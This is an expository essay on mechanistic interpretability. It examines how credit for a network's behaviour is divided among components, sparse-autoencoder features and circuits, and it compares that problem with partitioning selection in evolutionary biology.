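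Integrated gradients can also divide one layer's activity among the parts of an earlier layer. *Interpretability*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends this use but admits that there is no principled choice of baseline. Each layer's average seems a reasonable baseline, but applying a later layer to the earlier layer's average may not give the later layer's average. In the earlier example of a head that writes −1 or 1 and a later layer that squares it, the averages are 0 and 1, but the square of 0 is 0. The shares of the later layer's activity would then add up to 1 when measured from the head's baseline, and to 0 when measured from the later layer's own baseline. A reader of the post rejected the requirement that shares add up at all, arguing that no sensible method could meet it.

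### Predicting the effect of new ablations

Component scores can also be judged by how well they predict the results of new experiments. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, called COAR, which ablates many random sets of components and records the model's output each time. COAR then fits a regression that gives each component one score, so that the sum of the scores of the components left in place predicts the output.

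Shah and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier that they divided into 22,720 components. To fit the scores, they ablated 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the components. They then used the scores to predict the results of ablating new random sets of the same size. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results. The correlation was only 0.34 when the scores came from ablating each component on its own, and two methods based on integrated gradients also did poorly.

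Shah and colleagues used the scores to edit the model. By ablating just eight components, they reduced the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. So a component's score can be a useful guide to intervention even if its share of the credit is a matter of convention.

But a COAR score depends on how many components the experimenter ablates at a time. With the two redundant heads, removing one matters only if the other is already missing, so the regression gives each head a score equal to the chance that the other is missing. The score is 0.05 if the experimenter ablates a random 5% of components, and 0.5, the same as the Shapley value, if the experimenter ablates a random half.

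| Heads removed | Actual loss | Predicted from scores of 0.05 | Predicted from scores of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

No pair of scores can fit both rows, because each score would have to be 0 and their sum 1. Van Veelen's linear regressions had the same problem, since their slopes depended on which parents were in the population. Here the population is a set of ablated networks, and the experimenter chooses its makeup. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of separate scores is the wrong form for a network with many interactions, and suggest trying nonlinear models.

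In practice, their predictions got worse only slowly as they moved away from the conditions used for fitting. On a smaller image classifier, with scores fitted to ablations of 10% of the components, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when they ablated 12.5%, and to 0.68 at 15%. This is encouraging for predicting the effect of random damage. It is much weaker evidence about redundancy in a particular circuit, because random ablation hardly ever removes a component together with all of its backups. For example, ablating a random 5% of the heads in GPT-2 small removes about seven, so it can never remove all eleven heads that can supply the right name.

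## Choosing the units that receive credit

Engineers build heads and MLPs into a network, but many researchers prefer to give credit to learned features, which are patterns in the activations. They then have to decide how to describe the activations, which can be done exactly in many ways.

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, and the output score is h₁ + 2h₂ = 5. The first activation contributes 3 and the second contributes 2. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

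a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

and the same score is (3a + b)/√2. Since a is 2.83 and b is −1.41, a contributes 6 and b contributes −1. The sum is still 5. Other angles give the first coordinate any share from about −1.04 to 6.04, and the second gets the rest. An engineer could build the rotation into the network by rotating both the weights that write the activations and the weights that read them, and every output would stay the same.

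This example has no interaction, and the baseline is zero throughout. Experiments can't settle which shares are right either. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting a to zero lowers it by 6, but either set of coordinates is enough to predict both results, because setting a to zero is the same as changing the activations from (3, 1) to (1, −1).

Biologists made a similar move when they replaced x and X with x − X and X. Here it would give

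h₁ + 2h₂ = (h₁ − h₂) + 3h₂

with shares of 2 and 3. The second activation is still 1, but its share has risen from 2 to 3 because the other variable has changed. In the same way, the credit a learned feature gets can depend on which other features are on the list.

### Coordinates that the architecture favours

Some parts of a network do not allow this freedom. An MLP applies a simple function to each of its neurons separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back gives (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). The neurons are therefore a special set of coordinates. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention two harmless changes: reordering the neurons, and scaling a ReLU neuron's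 input up while scaling its output down by the same factor. Neither change affects how much a neuron contributes.

The residual stream has no such function. Heads and MLPs read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. Dividing by the stream's size favours no direction, though subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention scores unchanged, at least in the basic form of attention. But the boundaries between heads matter, because each head has its own softmax.

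A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture favours. These coordinates need not be meaningful, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas objects to relying on such "accidental structure" at all.

### Features learned by a second network

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes

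f = σ(Ex + e) and x̂ = Df + d

where E, e, D and d are learned. The function σ makes most entries of f zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x, and the second is a penalty for using too many features. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. A *transcoder* works similarly, but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Attribution graphs use features of this kind.

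Sparsity is a reason to prefer some coordinates to others. If the two activations in the earlier example were nearly always a multiple of (1, 1) or (−1, 1), the rotated axes would describe them with one number instead of two. But the coordinates a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary, the strength of its sparsity penalty, and the random seed that sets its starting weights.

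Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the effect of dictionary size with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information.

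The choice of dictionary also changes the attributions. Suppose blue alone adds 2 to a score, square alone adds 1, and having both adds a further 3. A researcher using the small dictionary has to decide how to split that 3 between blue and square. In the large dictionary, "blue square" is a single unit and gets all 6, so there is no interaction to split.

### Whether learned features are canonical

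Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test for completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two existing ones for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had something similar.

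Both kinds of feature appeared. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 13% higher. So the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and each step up in size examined in GPT-2 added new features.

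Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger features are not just sums of these smaller ones.

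Paulo and Belrose tested whether two autoencoders trained on the same part of a model learn the same features. They trained both on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each and the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

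Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine of them, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

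Here the dictionaries describe the same network, whereas in the earlier case retraining a model changed its SHAP rankings. Two dictionaries are equally good descriptions only if they fit the network equally well. Each leaves some error, and they can make their errors on different inputs, so their disagreement may not be purely a matter of convention.

### Features that recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They called a feature stable if its direction reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

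Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, to make the comparison fair given that they were active less often.

The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but divide it along different axes, as in the rotation example. They tested this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model. Where it does,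 researchers could credit the plane as a whole, since its total share is the same whichever axes are used.

The share of features that recur across runs depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would recur.

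*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a precondition for finding a model's true concepts, since runs that disagree cannot all be right. But agreement is not sufficient, because a method that always returned the original neurons would give identical results on every run. There can also be a trade-off between stability and accuracy. In the GPT-2 experiments, an older type of autoencoder had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling the features that recurred most across many runs and briefly retraining them, which gave a more stable dictionary with almost the same accuracy.

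Two features with similar directions can also have different effects, because they may be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing them. Li took features from autoencoders trained on two image models, removed each one, and separately removed its closest match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

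This standard is more useful than similarity for someone who wants to edit a model, because a feature that passes has the same effect whichever of the two runs the researcher used.

### Dividing the weights by brevity

Another approach is to divide up the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights into components using three criteria. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The criteria come from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best description of the data is the shortest.

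The first criterion is meant to stop features from splitting indefinitely. An autoencoder can keep adding narrower features to make its descriptions sparser. But if a layer applies one simple operation to every input, separate copies for each kind of input would add up to far more than the original weights.

In one test, a tiny network compressed five inputs into two activations. The method found one component for each input, and their directions matched the corresponding weights almost perfectly, though the components were about 11% too small. In another, 50 neurons computed 100 functions, and the method found a component for each function. It often needed extensive tuning to get these results, and it required too much computation for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by using pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction.

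Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They also set a stricter test, which requires that on any input the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, including combinations an algorithm picked to do as much damage as possible. The pieces held up moderately well against a short search for such combinations, but a longer search found some that wrecked the output.

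Some pieces span more than one unit of the architecture. One pair directed attention to recent words in several attention heads at once, so crediting a single head with that behaviour would miss part of the mechanism.

The method also made dictionary size much less important. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while in transcoders it grew roughly in line with dictionary size. But the pieces still varied with the seed. The directions they wrote to had an average similarity of 0.48 to their closest matches in another run, compared with 0.81 for conventionally trained transcoders. Part of the gap comes from the training goal, since transcoders scored only 0.44 when they were trained, like the pieces, to reproduce the model's final output.

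### Training networks to use chosen units

Researchers could also train the network so that its units are less arbitrary. Srinivas draws an analogy with gradients. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients, but training a model to be smooth makes its gradients less arbitrary. Srinivas suggests that similar constraints might work for internal features, but does not specify which constraints. Barez and colleagues list several methods that impose such constraints by making a network's features, weights or attention sparse during training.

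Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, choose the units before training. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has an extra layer just before the output, and each known concept has its own direction in that layer. The output score is exactly the sum of what the concepts contribute and what passes through unlabelled parts. They trained the model on text with some tokens masked, so a missing token is a kind of input it was trained on and can serve as a baseline.

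The drop in performance was small and did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

Training ties each known direction in Steerling-8B to a labelled concept, and the model uses that direction to produce its output. This is a more important advantage than the exact sum, which the rotated coordinates also had. Another team could choose a different list of concepts, but training on it would produce a different network rather than a different description of Steerling-8B. However, the sum covers only the last step, so it can show that a concept raised a word's score but not how the earlier layers detected that concept.

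### Discovering units or defining them

Researchers need a criterion for choosing between sets of units in an existing network. As in the rotation example, exact coordinate systems predict the effects of interventions equally well, so researchers cannot use those predictions to choose between them. The predictions can help them choose between learned dictionaries, which are approximations that vary in accuracy. Among equally accurate descriptions, researchers usually prefer the simplest, but which one is simplest depends on how they measure simplicity.

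Bushnaq and colleagues give a rule for when to merge two pieces of a network's weights into one component. If the pieces matter equally often and there are many components, merging them shortens the description when

α < [p/(1 − p)] × log₂(k)/2

Here k is the number of components, p is the probability that one piece matters on an input where the other does, and α is how heavily the researcher penalises large components. With 1,024 components and p = 0.5, the threshold for α is 5. The two pieces are one unit if α is 4 and two units if α is 6, and no experiment on the network could show which count is right. The researchers seldom needed to merge pieces, because most made sense on their own. But they acknowledge they have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and they doubt that a network must have a single correct set of mechanisms.

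The tests on tiny networks do not remove this doubt. Braun and colleagues compared their components with "ground truth" mechanisms, but in the five-input network they had identified those mechanisms partly by noting that they were simple, that they added up to the network's weights, and that only one was needed at a time. The test shows that the method can find units that meet the definition, but not that the definition is the only reasonable one.

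Still, a network may have nothing that meets a given definition. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same autoencoders and the same definition of stability. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features collapsed. This difference between the two networks was an experimental finding, even though the researchers chose what would count as stable.

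## Whether one behaviour has one circuit

Researchers who agree on the units can still disagree about which of them make up a circuit. Two circuits may share few parts and yet both preserve nearly all of a behaviour. In that case, it is unclear what it means to call one of them responsible for the behaviour.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Researchers usually describe a network as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to another if the first's output feeds into the second. A search method looks for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour. One widely used method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time, working back from the output. It replaces what an edge carries with the value from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. Faster methods use gradients to score all the edges at once and keep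 the highest-scoring ones.

Researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness. One measure is the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They may also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

If a network is redundant, the circuit that a search finds can depend on the order in which it examines the edges. Suppose that edges P and Q each carry enough information to produce the right answer. If ACDC examines P first, it removes P, because Q still supplies the answer, and then has to keep Q. If it examines Q first, it removes Q and keeps P. Both circuits pass the faithfulness test with no error but fail the reverse test, because the edge that ACDC removed can produce the answer alone.

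Two different explanations of a network do not always conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. They may propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse explanation and a detailed explanation of the same computation are compatible under this definition.

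### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

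Next, they tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation labels each neuron as a gate, such as AND or OR, by setting a cut-off above which the neuron's activation counts as 1. Under a valid interpretation, the values in one layer must determine those in the next. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let two neurons compute

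n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

and let the output be 3n₁ − 2n₂.

| Inputs equal to 1 | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Either neuron computes OR with a cut-off between 0 and 1, and AND with a cut-off between 1 and 2. We can therefore say that n₁ computes OR and n₂ computes AND, or the reverse. In both cases the output is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0, which is a correct way to compute XOR.

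When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits to save computation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

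Each of the 85 circuits would compute XOR if someone removed the rest of the network, and these 85 claims are all compatible. The circuits are competing explanations only of how the intact network gets its answer, and a circuit's success in isolation doesn't show that the intact network works that way.

### Circuits with few edges in common

Nobody can check every circuit in a pretrained language model, but researchers can look for different circuits that produce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised a search method for reusing edges it had already chosen. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the method found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges,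 an overlap of 4.1%. On the other benchmarks, which mostly tested grammatical agreement, pairs of circuits had overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies of 91% to 100%.

The circuits shared about twice as many edges as expected by chance. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges, would share about 46. Chen and colleagues, however, describe such overlaps as close to chance.

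The shared edges also mattered more than their number suggests. Across 20 searches on the name task, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues found that those 11 edges alone were enough for the model to choose the right name more than 90% of the time. With just three of them, which form a path through a single head, it chose correctly 86.7% of the time.

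They argue that even these three edges are not essential, because cutting any one of them in the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But cutting any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names. This pattern is strange for a simple path, which a single cut should break. When they barred the search from using any of the three edges, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they did find good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately. So whether these edges are necessary for the behaviour depends partly on what we count as one behaviour.

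Chen and colleagues also argue that faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. Their proof assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. A graph with 40 edges contains about 138 billion possible circuits of exactly 20 edges. If there are fewer distinguishable outputs than circuits, at least two circuits must give practically the same output. With enough circuits, some of these matching pairs must also share few edges.

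The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could agree because both fail at the task. The proof that both succeed depends on assuming that their outputs stay close to the full model's. It also leaves out interactions between edges, which are likely to be large when an experimenter removes most of a network. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

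### Whether the alternatives are backups

If these results mean that the network contains several routes to the answer, like the redundant heads described earlier, removing one route should leave another working. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike dormant backups. But when they removed the first circuit's edges and kept all the others, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit could not take over, even though about 93% of its edges remained. This is partly by design, because their method looks for circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour.

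Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in 75 circuits for copying rarer or more common tokens, taken from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% between two circuits for tokens of the same frequency and 36.6% between two circuits for tokens of different frequencies. Yet removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to below 0.5%.

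The alternative circuits relied on shared parts. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five token selections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In the same models, when internal activations were swapped between prompts with rarer and more common tokens, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits carry out the same computation. But the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common ones, while circuits for common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-token circuits being larger.

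Separate groups of neurons can also look like backups when they are not. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

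With true backups, altering one group would instead leave the answer unchanged, because the other group would still supply it. Simple addition explains the result better. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can lower the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can overturn it, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

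If a network contains backup circuits, the claim "this circuit produces the behaviour" is incomplete, and it is false if it means that no other circuit could. Experiments can show whether one circuit produced the answer while another could have taken over, or whether both contributed, so the claim isn't a matter of convention.

### Noise in the search

On a second reading, the differences between circuits come from the search method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change with the data. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each edge for each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. The gradient estimates used by faster methods varied more, with standard deviations often larger than the mean. The researchers then resampled each dataset 100 times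 and repeated the search. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found from resamples of the same dataset overlapped by 56% on average.

Some of this variation is real. The exact calculations have no estimation error, so an edge whose effect varies between prompts does matter more on some than on others. Many of the circuits were also poor. Those from the resampled data differed from the full model on an average of 44% of inputs, and differences between bad circuits are not evidence that a behaviour has several good ones. Méloux and colleagues say that such instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it.

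The copying circuits, which did perform well, provide better evidence of noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each selection of tokens, and about nine in ten of the edges that seemed specific to one selection appeared in only one of that selection's three circuits.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a remedy in *Certified Circuits*. They delete examples from a dataset at random, run the search on 1,000 of the resulting datasets, and keep only the components that the search chooses consistently enough. This gives a statistical guarantee that those components would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples (one, with the standard settings for images). On the name task in GPT-2 small, the filtered circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, whereas the ordinary method needed 30%. On a task of completing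 a range of years, it needed 1% instead of 4%.

This is good evidence that ordinary searches pick up many unnecessary edges. But a stable circuit may not be the only circuit for the behaviour. In the example with P and Q, a search that always examines P first will keep Q every time the data is resampled. Q would then pass the filter, and P would pass instead if the search always examined Q first.

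Search order also affects the resulting circuit in practice. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 at a fixed threshold, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. The circuits for the name task averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

When an edge enters a circuit because of which prompts the researchers happened to sample, the claim that it belongs to the mechanism may be false, and more data can correct it. The choice between edges P and Q is arbitrary, so more data can't settle it. It is a fact that either edge is enough, but reporting only Q as the circuit is a convention.

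### Tests that too many circuits pass

The third reading is that the circuits differ in ways the usual tests miss. The two interpretations of the small XOR network are an example. An input with a single 1 gives both neurons an activation of 1. We can then replace n₁'s activation with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If n₁ computes OR, its label is still 1, so the output should still count as 1. If n₁ computes AND, its label changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 0. The actual output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1 if the cut-off is one half. The OR interpretation passes every swap of this kind. The AND interpretation is therefore false, although the choice between the two had looked like a convention.

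A stricter test can still leave several explanations. Méloux and colleagues used swaps like these to look for places where their network might implement either of two candidate algorithms for XOR. They found 159 matches that passed the test perfectly.

Still, stricter criteria can make circuits overlap more. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when the search only required circuits to predict the right name, and 34% when it required them to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

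The three-edge circuit probably also passes for the wrong reason. Its only head receives values but no queries or keys, so the words in the sentence can't affect where it attends. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", John appears twice and Mary once. A head that lowers the score of every name it reads would lower John's more, which would favour Mary without tracking who gave what to whom. A prompt that mentioned Mary three times would test this explanation.

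Anani and colleagues' image results have a similar weakness, because the researchers tested a circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles. A circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would score 100% on this test. On one set of difficult images, their circuits averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full network. These circuits may contain useful crocodile detectors, but they do not reproduce the network's behaviour.

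A group of neurons may affect a model's answer but have little to do with the question. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The right answer's lead fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect. The model needed these neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no evidence that they stored the answer or any other information about a particular country.

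Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that these two rules relied on different components in six of the models. In those models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. In the main copying experiment, by contrast, edges specific to one selection of tokens helped 81% to 97% as much on the other selections as on that one. The tests can distinguish two mechanisms as different as copying and recall, but they might miss a subtler difference within the copying circuits.

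## Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

The arithmetic of partitioning is the same for evolving populations and neural networks, but researchers have very different evidence for choosing between partitions. Biologists usually have to infer how a population works from how many offspring each individual had, whereas researchers studying a network can read every weight and change any activation.

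### Known equations

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that scientists who only observe a system can rarely identify its mechanism, because many mechanisms would produce the same data. The theory that bad air causes disease lasted a long time because foul-smelling places were less healthy. It lost ground only when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to microbes. Biologists who disagree about group selection can be in a similar position. Martins and Nomura note that the process behind the figures, not the algebra, determines whether the between-group term of a Price partition represents selection on groups, and biologists may not know that process.

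Researchers do know the process in a network, so nobody can defend a partition by hoping that an undiscovered mechanism will support it. They can also easily run the kind of experiment that *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* proposes for water striders, which blocks one route by which the group affects the individual.

Layer normalisation is a case where this works. In the earlier example, raising the last entry of the list 1, 1, 1, 0 to 1 lowered the other three results from 0.25 to 0. If an experimenter repeats the change but holds the calculated mean at its old value of 0.75, the three results stay at 0.25. The change therefore lowered the results by raising the mean, and an account on which the mean has no effect is wrong about this network. Someone can still describe the fall as a loss of relative standing, but only if they accept that the mean caused it.

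The result depends on how the network does the calculation. An engineer could adjust the preceding layers' weights to write each entry with the mean already removed. The outputs would be the same for every input, but there would be no separate mean to hold constant. Whether the mean is a step in the calculation is therefore a fact about a particular network that can't be determined from the function it computes.

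In other cases no intervention helps. When an attention weight and a value both rise, as in the earlier example, their product has no further parts to block, so no experiment on the head favours one split of the interaction. Full access to a network therefore settles many questions that biologists have to leave open, but it also shows more clearly which choices are conventional. (Nobody can run every possible intervention on a large network, so some disagreements about real models still come from ignorance.)

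### Populations and single prompts

The Price equation describes how a population's average changes, whereas many attributions concern a model's output on one prompt. In van Veelen's test, coefficients that change with the make-up of the population are a sign that a regression lacks a term. Researchers can't apply this test to a single prompt, which has no make-up to vary, but they can apply it to claims about many prompts, and they can choose the mix of prompts freely.

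Take again the model

f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂

and let x₁ and x₂ record whether a prompt contains each of two words. A researcher runs the model on many prompts and fits a regression with a term for each word but no interaction. If the words occur independently, the coefficient for the first word is 2 plus three times the proportion of prompts that contain the second. It is 2.3 if 10% of them do and 4.7 if 90% do. A regression that includes the interaction returns 2, 1 and 3 for any mix that contains all four combinations of words. The change from 2.3 to 4.7 reveals that the simpler regression is missing something.

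The test is in one way easier to apply to networks than to animals. An animal's number of offspring varies by chance, but a network's output scores for a given prompt normally do not, so a regression with every necessary term fits exactly. But a real language model has so many interactions that no short regression is likely to fit exactly. The coefficients of a short regression will usually change a little as the prompts change, and researchers have to decide how much change is acceptable.

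They also have to keep the baseline fixed. For the head that wrote 10 on half of the prompts and 12 on the rest, mean ablation lowered the score by 1 on a prompt where the head wrote 12. If the head wrote 12 on only a tenth of the prompts, mean ablation would lower the score on such a prompt by 1.8. The description of the head is complete in both cases, but the figure changes because the average falls from 11 to 10.2.

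Even a complete regression does not determine how to divide the output on one prompt. For a prompt with both words and a baseline with neither, the Shapley value gives shares of 3.5 and 2.5, and changing the first word first gives 2 and 4. Both pairs stay the same whatever other prompts the researcher uses, so Lewontin's objection that an analysis of variance holds only for the population studied does not apply to them. For the same reason, the researcher cannot use van Veelen's test to choose between them.

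### Matching a network to an algorithm

Biologists can usually identify the organisms and groups before they divide selection between them. But learned features come out of the analysis itself, and many of them change when researchers repeat it with another random seed. Researchers can therefore also disagree about which units to use, before they ask how much of the behaviour to attribute to each.

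*Causal abstraction* is an attempt to test such choices with interventions. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and look for parts of the network that play the role of its variables. For example, the task might be to answer yes if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and no otherwise. An algorithm could check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Given two squares followed by a star and a moon, it finds that only the first pair matches, so it answers no. If we replace the result for the first pair with "different", taken from a run on other objects, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes yes.

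Researchers then make the corresponding swap in the network. An *alignment map* translates a layer's activations into a new list of variables, one or more of which should stand for "the first pair matches". The researchers run the network on both inputs, swap those variables, translate the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The map's score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Distributed alignment search* trains the map to maximise this score, usually allowing only rotations of the activations.

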